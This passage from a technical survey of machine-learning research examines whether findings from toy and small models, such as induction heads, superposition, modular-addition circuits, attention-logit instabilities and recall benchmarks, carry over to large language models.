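Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no such rise and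 formed no induction heads.

Two experiments tested whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, which meant the model no longer needed a head in an earlier layer to supply it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it sooner. In the second, the researchers ablated (removed) heads from trained models and measured the effect. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

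The evidence was weaker for ordinary transformers, which also have MLP blocks that process each token separately. In-context learning in these models can depend on how heads and MLP blocks interact, so ablating a head does not isolate its contribution. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints from each training run. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words between English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another matched phrases by type, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right type.

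They also gave an alternative explanation for the timing. The early improvement might occur when a model learns the general ability to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that ability, and larger models would have more room for the others.

### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

"In-context learning" also commonly means doing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given "hot, cold; big, small; fast" may continue with "slow". In 2023, two groups found that some attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make it do the task without any useful examples.

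Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with unshuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

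Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven models none did. But heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other, so ablating the strongest induction heads could also remove some function-vector heads. Earlier studies had not taken this into account. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either type had a similar effect.

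The measure that Olsson and colleagues used gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the loss difference between early and late tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using one name for two quantities, as in the dispute over information compression.

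Later experiments support a large role for induction heads in tasks close to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between induction heads and function-vector heads as Yin and Steinhardt. It also found that ablating induction heads did more harm to predictions later in the text, while the harm from ablating function-vector heads levelled off.

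MLP blocks are involved as well as attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in small open models and, separately, the MLP block in the same layer, and found that the MLP block mattered at least as much. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, ablating the MLP block lowered a copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

Large models also seem to use the circuit's design for other tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models addition examples in which every answer was one too high. A group of heads picked up the "add one" rule from the examples and applied it to the next sum, much as an induction head copies a token. The paper found similar heads in three other models with seven or eight billion parameters.

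Induction heads therefore transferred both as a phenomenon and as a mechanism, but their ranking against other mechanisms did not, because function-vector heads became more important for few-shot tasks as models grew. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn function-vector heads. Removing induction heads during training would test this, but they did not try it.

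### Superposition, or more features than dimensions

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes the models hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a word being French or a text being about a particular person.

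Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a network that compresses n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses x, its transpose Wᵀ expands the result, and b is a vector of adjustable constants. Each feature in x is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

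The simplest case stores two features in one number. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the network works as follows:

| Input x | Compressed value Wx | Value before ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Each feature interferes with the other, but ReLU replaces the negative value with zero, so the network recovers either feature perfectly when it is active alone. It fails only when both are active. If each feature is active with probability p and both are equally important, the average loss is p²/3, compared with p/3 for storing one feature and ignoring the other. With p = 0.1, sharing the dimension reduces the loss tenfold. The advantage disappears if both features are always active or if there is no ReLU to remove the interference.

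The same trade-off appears in larger networks. The toy network with five features and two dimensions ignored three features when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A space with many dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension.

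Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of these results would apply to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model. The basic argument requires only that the data contain more useful features than the network has dimensions and that few features are active at once. Both conditions are plausible for language. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors with a few thousand entries, and any one passage involves few of them.

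A network can store features in superposition and still drop others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later analysis of the toy model, calls this partial representation and distinguishes it from full representation, in which the network keeps every feature.

### A link to scaling laws

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to predict how loss depends on a model's width, m. In their version, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α.

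Without superposition, the network stores the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features, which falls as m^(−(α−1)) when α is above 1. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between directions in an m-dimensional space is typically about 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of α.

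For language, where α is about 1, extra width would hardly reduce the loss without superposition, but with strong superposition, doubling the width would halve the part of the loss that depends on width.

Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and the rows of each model's final layer as the features' directions. The rows overlapped, and their average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91). The published Chinchilla results implied m^(−0.88).

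The overlap measurement is weak evidence by itself, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The exponents are better evidence, since they are close to 1 and far from the value predicted if there were no superposition. But the wider models in these families were also deeper, so depth could have produced part of the improvement. Liu, Liu and Gore assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. A set of models that differ only in width would be a cleaner test. Liu, Liu and Gore also don't explain why language models have strong superposition. They produced it in their toy model by pushing each feature's vector towards a length of 1, which language-model training does not do.

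Superposition has therefore been found in large language models as well as in toy models, and the toy model gives a plausible reason for it. The toy model's numerical law may also hold in large models, though the evidence for that comes from one analysis of existing models.

### Sparse autoencoders test more than superposition

If features overlap, looking at individual neurons will not reveal them. Researchers therefore developed sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find the features in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector z as

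z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_h d_h

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each f is how strongly the corresponding feature is active. There are more directions (h) than entries in z, and training encourages most f values to be zero. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) points out that this design assumes both superposition and linear representation, the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction.

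In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used the method to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model's activations. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers made this feature much stronger than normal, the model kept bringing up the bridge and described itself as the bridge, which is causal evidence that the feature influenced the model's output. However, about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in the researchers' sample, and the autoencoders' reconstructions left out part of the original activations.

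Joshua Engels and colleagues questioned the assumption that a feature is a single direction. They found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Moving a point around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A standard sparse autoencoder can represent such a circle only by dividing it among several features.

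Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also performed poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of those activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

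These results do not count against superposition. The linear probe's success shows that the activations contained the information, and the autoencoder failed to recover all of it. But finding millions of features does not prove that a model uses superposition, because the autoencoder has more directions than dimensions by design. The toy model showed why features might overlap, but not that they could be separated in a network whose true features are unknown.

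### Trigonometric addition in a one-layer transformer

The most complete account of a learned algorithm is for addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap around to zero at the prime, like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113. With full-batch training and strong weight decay, the network grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

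The network had learned to place each number on several circles and to add numbers by rotating around them. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The first layer turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
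3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network therefore used five frequencies and added their scores. Different wrong answers score highly at each frequency, so only the right answer scores highly at all five.

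These cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These removal experiments are strong causal evidence, but they apply to one way of training the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the hyperparameters led small networks to learn different circuits for the same task.

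### How language models add

Language models mostly process ordinary addition of numbers written in base ten. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers below 100. All three represented a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix.

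To test whether GPT-J used this code, researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix for another number. If the model uses the helix, the score for the sum with the other number should rise. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activations for that number and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose approximation of the same size.

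Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moved the codes for the two numbers to the final position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 produced a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. This sequence closely resembles the toy model's algorithm. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they did not show that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also had less influence on Llama's answers than on those of the other two models.

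Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a different account in 2025, based on the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum. Another handled the last digits, using features that worked like entries in a lookup table. One of these features was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and it made answers ending in 5 more likely. The model combined the two results to get 95.

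| | One-layer transformer | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Numbers below 100 | Two-digit numbers |
| Code for numbers | Circles with five learned frequencies | A line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Features for approximate size and last digit |
| How it combines them | Trigonometric identities | Unknown step in the MLP blocks | Size estimate and last-digit lookup in parallel |

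The accounts of the two language models may be partly compatible. A feature for numbers ending in 6 is periodic, since it is active at every tenth number, and waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can be combined to pick out one last digit. The teams also used different methods. Lindsey's team used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which may split a circle into separate features, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted circles from the start. They also cite a study of the same three models in which Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models do arithmetic with many specialized rules instead of a single algorithm.

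Periodic codes for numbers therefore appear in large language models too, but only part of the toy model's mechanism transferred. The periods differ because they depend on the task. The toy model could use almost any frequency, whereas a language model benefits from periods that match the decimal system. The mechanism also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied treat each of these numbers as one token, but Gemma 2 9B treats each digit as a separate token, so it needs additional steps.

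### Why in-context learning as gradient descent has not transferred as well

In all three cases, the cause of the toy result also applies to large models. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, and attention layers can find them. Language has more features than a model has dimensions, and most features are rare. The last digit repeats every ten numbers. None of these causes depends on full-batch training or thousands of passes over the data, although the modular-addition network needed both.

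However, a shared architecture is not enough for a mechanism to transfer. According to another explanation of in-context learning, a transformer runs gradient descent inside its layers, using the examples in the prompt as training data. Several groups developed this idea using linear regression, where the prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and the model must predict y for a new x.

Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size η on the average of the losses ½(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². Its weights become

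w = (η/N)(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)

and its prediction for x is

w·x = (η/N)[y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)]

An attention head can calculate the same sum by using x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as the information it copies. The result is exact if the attention is linear, meaning it omits the softmax function that normally turns match scores into percentages. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that small linear-attention networks trained on such problems learned almost exactly this solution.

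It is much less certain whether pretrained language models do anything similar. The toy networks trained only on regression problems, so gradient descent was a direct way to reduce their loss. A language model trains on text, where copying a phrase or recognizing a familiar task is often more useful. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi raised this objection in 2023, and added that the weights in the theoretical constructions don't resemble those of real models.

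Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, either giving the model examples in the prompt or training it on the same examples. The order of the examples affected the two processes differently, and the processes changed the model's predicted probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence remained an unproven hypothesis. They tested only particular forms of gradient descent, so their results do not rule out some other learning algorithm inside the model.

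Damai Dai and colleagues had provided earlier evidence in favour in 2022, when they reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning changed the activations of GPT models in similar ways. Gilad Deutch and colleagues later applied similar measures to untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt, and found comparable similarity scores.

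## Can small models reproduce the problems of large ones?

Researchers can also start from a problem in large models and look for a small model that has it too. Small models have reproduced two kinds of failure in large training runs, as well as the weak recall that makes some architectures perform worse than transformers. This approach tends to be safer than starting from a toy model's result, because researchers already know how the large model behaves and can correct the small model if it behaves differently. The remaining risk is that both models show the same symptom for different reasons.

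### Attention logits that grow too large

An attention head's match score for a query q and a key k is called an attention logit:

z = q·k / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax then gives each token an attention weight proportional to e^z.

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, so their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If both logits grow tenfold, the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the head attends almost entirely to one token. Training can hardly correct a softmax that is saturated in this way, because the slope of a weight p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which has fallen from 0.20 to 0.00005.

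Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 while training an image transformer with 22 billion parameters. They solved it with QK-norm, which normalizes every query and key before the dot product. Apart from a learned scaling factor, a normalized vector with d entries has length √d, so after attention's usual division by √d, the logit cannot exceed √d, or 8 for d = 64.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reproduced the failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. Without QK-norm, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as models grew. A learning rate that is safe for a small model can therefore fail in a large one, which explains why teams had seen the problem only at scale. QK-norm also prevented the failure in the small models, and with it a 1.2-billion-parameter model could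 train at a learning rate of 0.3.

The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that attention is especially fragile to this growth because a logit is the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the weights. Doubling the length of both vectors quadruples the logit.

### Output logits and sensitivity to the learning rate

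The other failure occurs in the model's last layer, which gives each possible next token i an output logit yᵢ and a probability

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ)/Z

where Z is the sum of e^y over all tokens. Adding the same number to every output logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not fix their overall level. In unstable runs they drift to very negative values, and the loss diverges late in training. The developers of PaLM, a large Google language model, had dealt with this by adding a penalty called z-loss, 0.0001 × (log Z)², which keeps Z close to 1.

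Wortsman and colleagues saw the same drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, and z-loss stopped it. Without weight decay or z-loss, the problem appeared at every size they tested. These models already had QK-norm, so a diverging loss is not enough to identify which of the two instabilities caused it.

To compare models, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as the average, over a range of learning rates, of

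min(final loss, initial loss) − best loss

They used seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Each run's loss is capped at the initial loss, which limits how much a diverged run can count. For example, if the initial loss is 10.4, five runs reach the best loss of 3, and two diverge, the sensitivity is 2 × (10.4 − 3)/7, or about 2.1.

QK-norm greatly reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, but the sensitivity still rose with model size, and faster with depth than with width. A longer warm-up also reduced it. MuP kept the best learning rate stable across widths, as intended, but did not reduce the sensitivity or remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates.

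### Predicting a failure before it happens

Wortsman and colleagues also used the small models to predict a failure. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps and fitted a curve to its growth with model size. Every run in which this logit had passed 10,000 diverged. The curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-norm. They trained the model and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

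The threshold of 10,000 came from runs that had already failed. To test whether a small model could have revealed it, researchers forced the largest logit in a 10-million-parameter network to chosen values. The loss began to rise at about 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than the loss of a model with no attention or MLP layers.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" also looks for a problem that nobody had documented well. The constant ε in Adam's denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and once they were about as small as ε, the updates became too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. Developers would normally use a far lower learning rate, so the experiment points to a risk in further scaling but doesn't show that current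 runs have the problem.

### Muon and the logits of Kimi K2

These experiments used AdamW, and a different optimizer can make the same failure more common. Moonshot AI's Kimi team encountered exploding attention logits while scaling up from Moonlight, its 16-billion-parameter model, and saw them more often with Muon than with AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that when the team trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active per token, using plain Muon, the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. The team says logits that large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence.

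QK-norm did not suit the model because its attention design saves memory by storing a compressed form of the keys, so the full keys are not available to normalize when the model generates text. Capping the logits after the dot product was also inadequate, since the dot products themselves could keep growing. The team introduced QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights instead:

1. During each training step, record the largest logit S in each head.
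2. If S exceeds a threshold τ, multiply the head's query and key weights by √(τ/S) each after the update.

With τ = 100 and S = 400, for example, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which reduces the logit to 100. The part of the queries and keys that encodes position needs a slightly different rule. Only a few heads had exploding logits, so the method leaves most of the network unchanged. In the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 itself, the largest logits soon reached the cap of 100 and fell below it after about 30% of training. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip for the same purpose in another large model trained with Muon.

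Moonshot could have used a small AdamW model to learn what very large logits do, but not how often Muon would produce them. Even a small model trained with Muon can fail to reproduce the problem if it differs from the large one in a detail that affects the logits. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found no logit explosion in a 160-million-parameter model trained with Muon, but that model had normalization in its attention layers, so the result doesn't show whether an unnormalized model of that size would have had the problem.

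### A recall task that matches a gap in real text

Small models can also isolate a weakness in an architecture. Gated convolutions are an alternative to attention that uses less compute. They mix tokens using weights that depend on the distance between them, then multiply the result by another function of the input. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that gated convolutions had higher perplexity than attention.

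Most of the gap came from associative recall, the kind of copying that induction heads do, such as predicting "Rice" after a second "Tim" in a passage about Tim Rice. The team approximated such cases by looking for repeated word pairs that were rare in the training data. These cases made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. Their share of the gap ranged from about 40% for a convolution without gating to 100% for two of the gated designs.

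At about 150 million parameters, Hyena, one of those two, had a loss on the recall tokens 0.84 higher than that of attention. Those tokens are only 6.4% of the total, but the difference still adds 0.054 to the average loss, about the size of the whole gap of 0.05. On recall tokens, even a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model did worse than a 70-million-parameter transformer.

This was surprising because gated convolutions had already solved an artificial recall task perfectly. In that task, the model read a list of pairs and answered one query at the end, usually with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at different positions and from a much larger vocabulary, so Arora and colleagues designed multi-query associative recall to include these features. On sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the new task with a width of 64. Gated convolutions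 needed a width at least as large as the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy. Their fixed filters retrieve information from set distances back, but the matching pair can be at any distance.

The old task shows why a known target helps. Its results wrongly suggested that the two architectures were equally good at recall, and only the comparison with real text revealed the error.

The team also tested the explanation in language models. They added attention to three layers of a 354-million-parameter convolutional model, but only at tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a full attention model. Applying attention at random positions instead gave 12.94. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the change targeted the suspected weakness and removed most of the gap.

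### Ranking new architectures with artificial tasks

Using such tasks to choose new architectures is riskier, because the ranking at large scale is not yet known. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) built MAD, a suite of six tasks: three kinds of recall, selective copying, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorizing fixed pairs. They tested 21 architectures as two-block networks, then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

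For successive improvements to Hyena, the average MAD score correlated linearly with perplexity at the best model size for each compute budget. Designs that mixed attention with other layers did best on the small tasks. Mixing also helped in the language models, where making a quarter of the layers attention gave a lower perplexity than using only Hyena or only attention. The correlation was noisier between different families of architecture, where a developer would most need a reliable ranking. The memorization scores varied too little to predict anything.

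Two details limit the result further. Poli and colleagues tuned each architecture separately on the small tasks, but used one learning rate for all language models of the same size. They also found that the ranking of architectures changed when models read single bytes instead of larger tokens, so a single MAD ranking cannot be right for both cases.

Canon layers have had a larger test. In the 2025 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu developed them with five artificial tasks. One task lists links between items and asks which item comes k links after a given one, without letting the model write out the steps. A Canon layer adds a weighted sum of nearby vectors to the vector h at position t:

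h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

The weights w are learned separately for each entry. Without this layer, a transformer has to use attention even to get information from the previous token.

Allen-Zhu also tested linear models, which replace attention's growing store of past tokens with a memory of fixed size. The simplest, gated linear attention (GLA), gradually weakens old memories and adds new ones. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first compares new information with what the memory already holds, then writes only a correction. Canon layers raised the number of links GLA could follow from one to four and made it about as good as GDN.

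The 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* compares these findings with 64 larger training runs:

| Finding in models below 100 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN | Match, but within noise | Match |
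| Linear models are worse at retrieval | Visible but less convincing | Clearly visible |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | Untestable, as all models fail | Untestable, as nearly all models are close to chance |

The middle column shows how medium-sized experiments can mislead. Differences between random seeds were larger than the gain from Canon layers, so the result looked negative. The artificial tasks avoided this by giving the model many examples of one skill, which ordinary web text rarely provides.

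At eight billion parameters, the model with Canon layers scored 62.4% on MMLU, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary transformer, and it matched the transformer's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. Results on the small tasks had predicted the direction of the gain but not its size. Position encoding also had a smaller role in the large Canon models, so the gain comes from the two changes combined. Each model was trained with two learning rates but only one random seed. Even so, the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run at every scale.

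### The same symptom with a different cause

A fix that works in both small and large models is good evidence that they share a problem, but it may not identify the underlying cause. QK-norm limits attention logits whether they grow because of a high learning rate, a larger model, the Muon optimizer or something else. Its success shows that large logits were causing the problem, but a separate experiment is needed to show why they grew.

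The loss can also rise for reasons unrelated to logits. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but did not study sudden loss spikes, which other researchers have linked to the edge of stability. In one of Xiao's crossovers, QK-norm removed the spikes, but the poor learning-rate rule still led to a higher loss.

Recall can also fail for different reasons. The gated convolutions in *Zoology* failed because they were too narrow for the length of the sequence. The linear models in the 2026 runs of *Physics of Language Models* had far more memory than they needed to store five people's birth years. Yet with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the best eight-billion-parameter linear model retrieved the right year only 68% of the time, while both transformers exceeded 97%. Allen-Zhu concludes that linear models learn this skill slowly, and that longer training or better data might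 correct it. Widening the model would be the natural fix for the gated convolutions but might do little for the linear models. Adding some attention layers helps in both cases, so an experiment that tried only that could not show which problem a model had.

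## Is there universal behaviour that small models can reveal?

Researchers disagree about whether small networks can reveal laws that hold for neural networks in general. Optimists point to behaviour that very different networks share, but sceptics reply that many well-known effects in small networks hardly ever occur in practice. Architectural symmetries are good evidence for the optimists because small and large networks can share them, though a law that follows from a symmetry can still fail under a different optimizer. The evidence that capable networks develop similar internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

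### The case for a general theory

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, such as the loss or the sharpness, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They are optimistic partly because deep learning is easy to measure. Researchers know the exact training rule and can record every weight and gradient, so the main obstacle is complexity.

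Their evidence includes solvable networks, infinite-width limits, scaling laws and muP. They also describe behaviour that different systems share. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images when their data, computation and training recipes match. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Datasets share patterns too. Word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and so do the frequency spectra of many images and sounds. If very different networks behave alike, the explanation probably lies in what they have in common, which should make it simpler than a full account of any one network.

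Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which is that finite networks approximate infinitely large ones, as a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere with a grid. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation, and under the hypothesis so does a wider and deeper network. Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

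A benefit of finite size is therefore not enough by itself. Moderately wide image networks outperformed extremely wide ones under the 1/√n scaling, but the 1/n scaling is another way to get that benefit because it preserves feature learning at infinite width. The benefit of small batches is harder to replace. In Min's experiments on repeated data, the noise from small batches reduced overfitting, and tuning weight decay replaced only part of that effect, though some other regularizer might replace the rest.

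The hypothesis also has to specify which infinite limit a network approximates. If width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit every training example, and this limit cannot explain how loss depends on model size. Simon and colleagues suggest that a theory of scaling laws probably needs a limit in which data and parameters grow together.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives only limited support to toy models. A small network is further from the limit than a large one, so more of its behaviour may be approximation error. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of large networks.

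### A conservation law from symmetry

Deep linear networks provide a good example of a toy result with a more general cause. Consider f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the layer nearest the input. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change as

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

where G is the slope of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Both W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ then change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂), so their difference stays constant:

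W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ = constant

This holds for any dataset. If the two layers start out balanced, with a difference of zero, they stay balanced throughout training.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, traced laws of this kind to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss the same. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the output. The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it:

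g_in · w_in = g_out · w_out

Here g_in and g_out are the gradients for the incoming weights w_in and the outgoing weights w_out. Under gradient flow, the squared lengths of w_in and w_out change at rates of −2g_in·w_in and −2g_out·w_out. These rates are equal, so the difference between the squared lengths stays constant. The argument also works for ReLU neurons, and other common components have their own symmetries:

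| Component | Change that leaves the output the same | What stays constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights by c and divide outgoing weights by c | Difference between their squared lengths |
| Weights before batch normalization | Multiply them all by c | Their squared length |
| Weights before softmax | Add the same number to all the weights from one feature | The sum of those weights |

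Real training takes finite steps, which break some of these laws slightly. In the smallest linear network, f(x) = w₂w₁x, one step of gradient descent multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to w₂w₁. With η = 0.01 and g = 1, the difference shrinks by 0.01% per step. If g stayed at 1, it would shrink by 63% over 10,000 steps, but g normally falls as the network learns.

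Kunin and colleagues derived formulas for how finite steps and weight decay break the laws, and tested them on VGG-16, a standard image network. The predictions matched the measured values almost exactly across 100 passes through the data. However, researchers can forecast a run with only the formula for the weights before softmax, because the other two require gradient sizes that have to be measured during training.

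The broken laws can still be useful. For weights before a normalization layer, finite steps increase the length of the weight vector and weight decay reduces it. The balance between these effects helped explain why Muon's measured advantage depended so much on weight decay.

In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extended the conservation laws to transformers and to networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. A block has the same conservation laws with or without the skip connection. Under suitable assumptions, SGD approximately preserves these laws, with an error that scales as the square of the step size.

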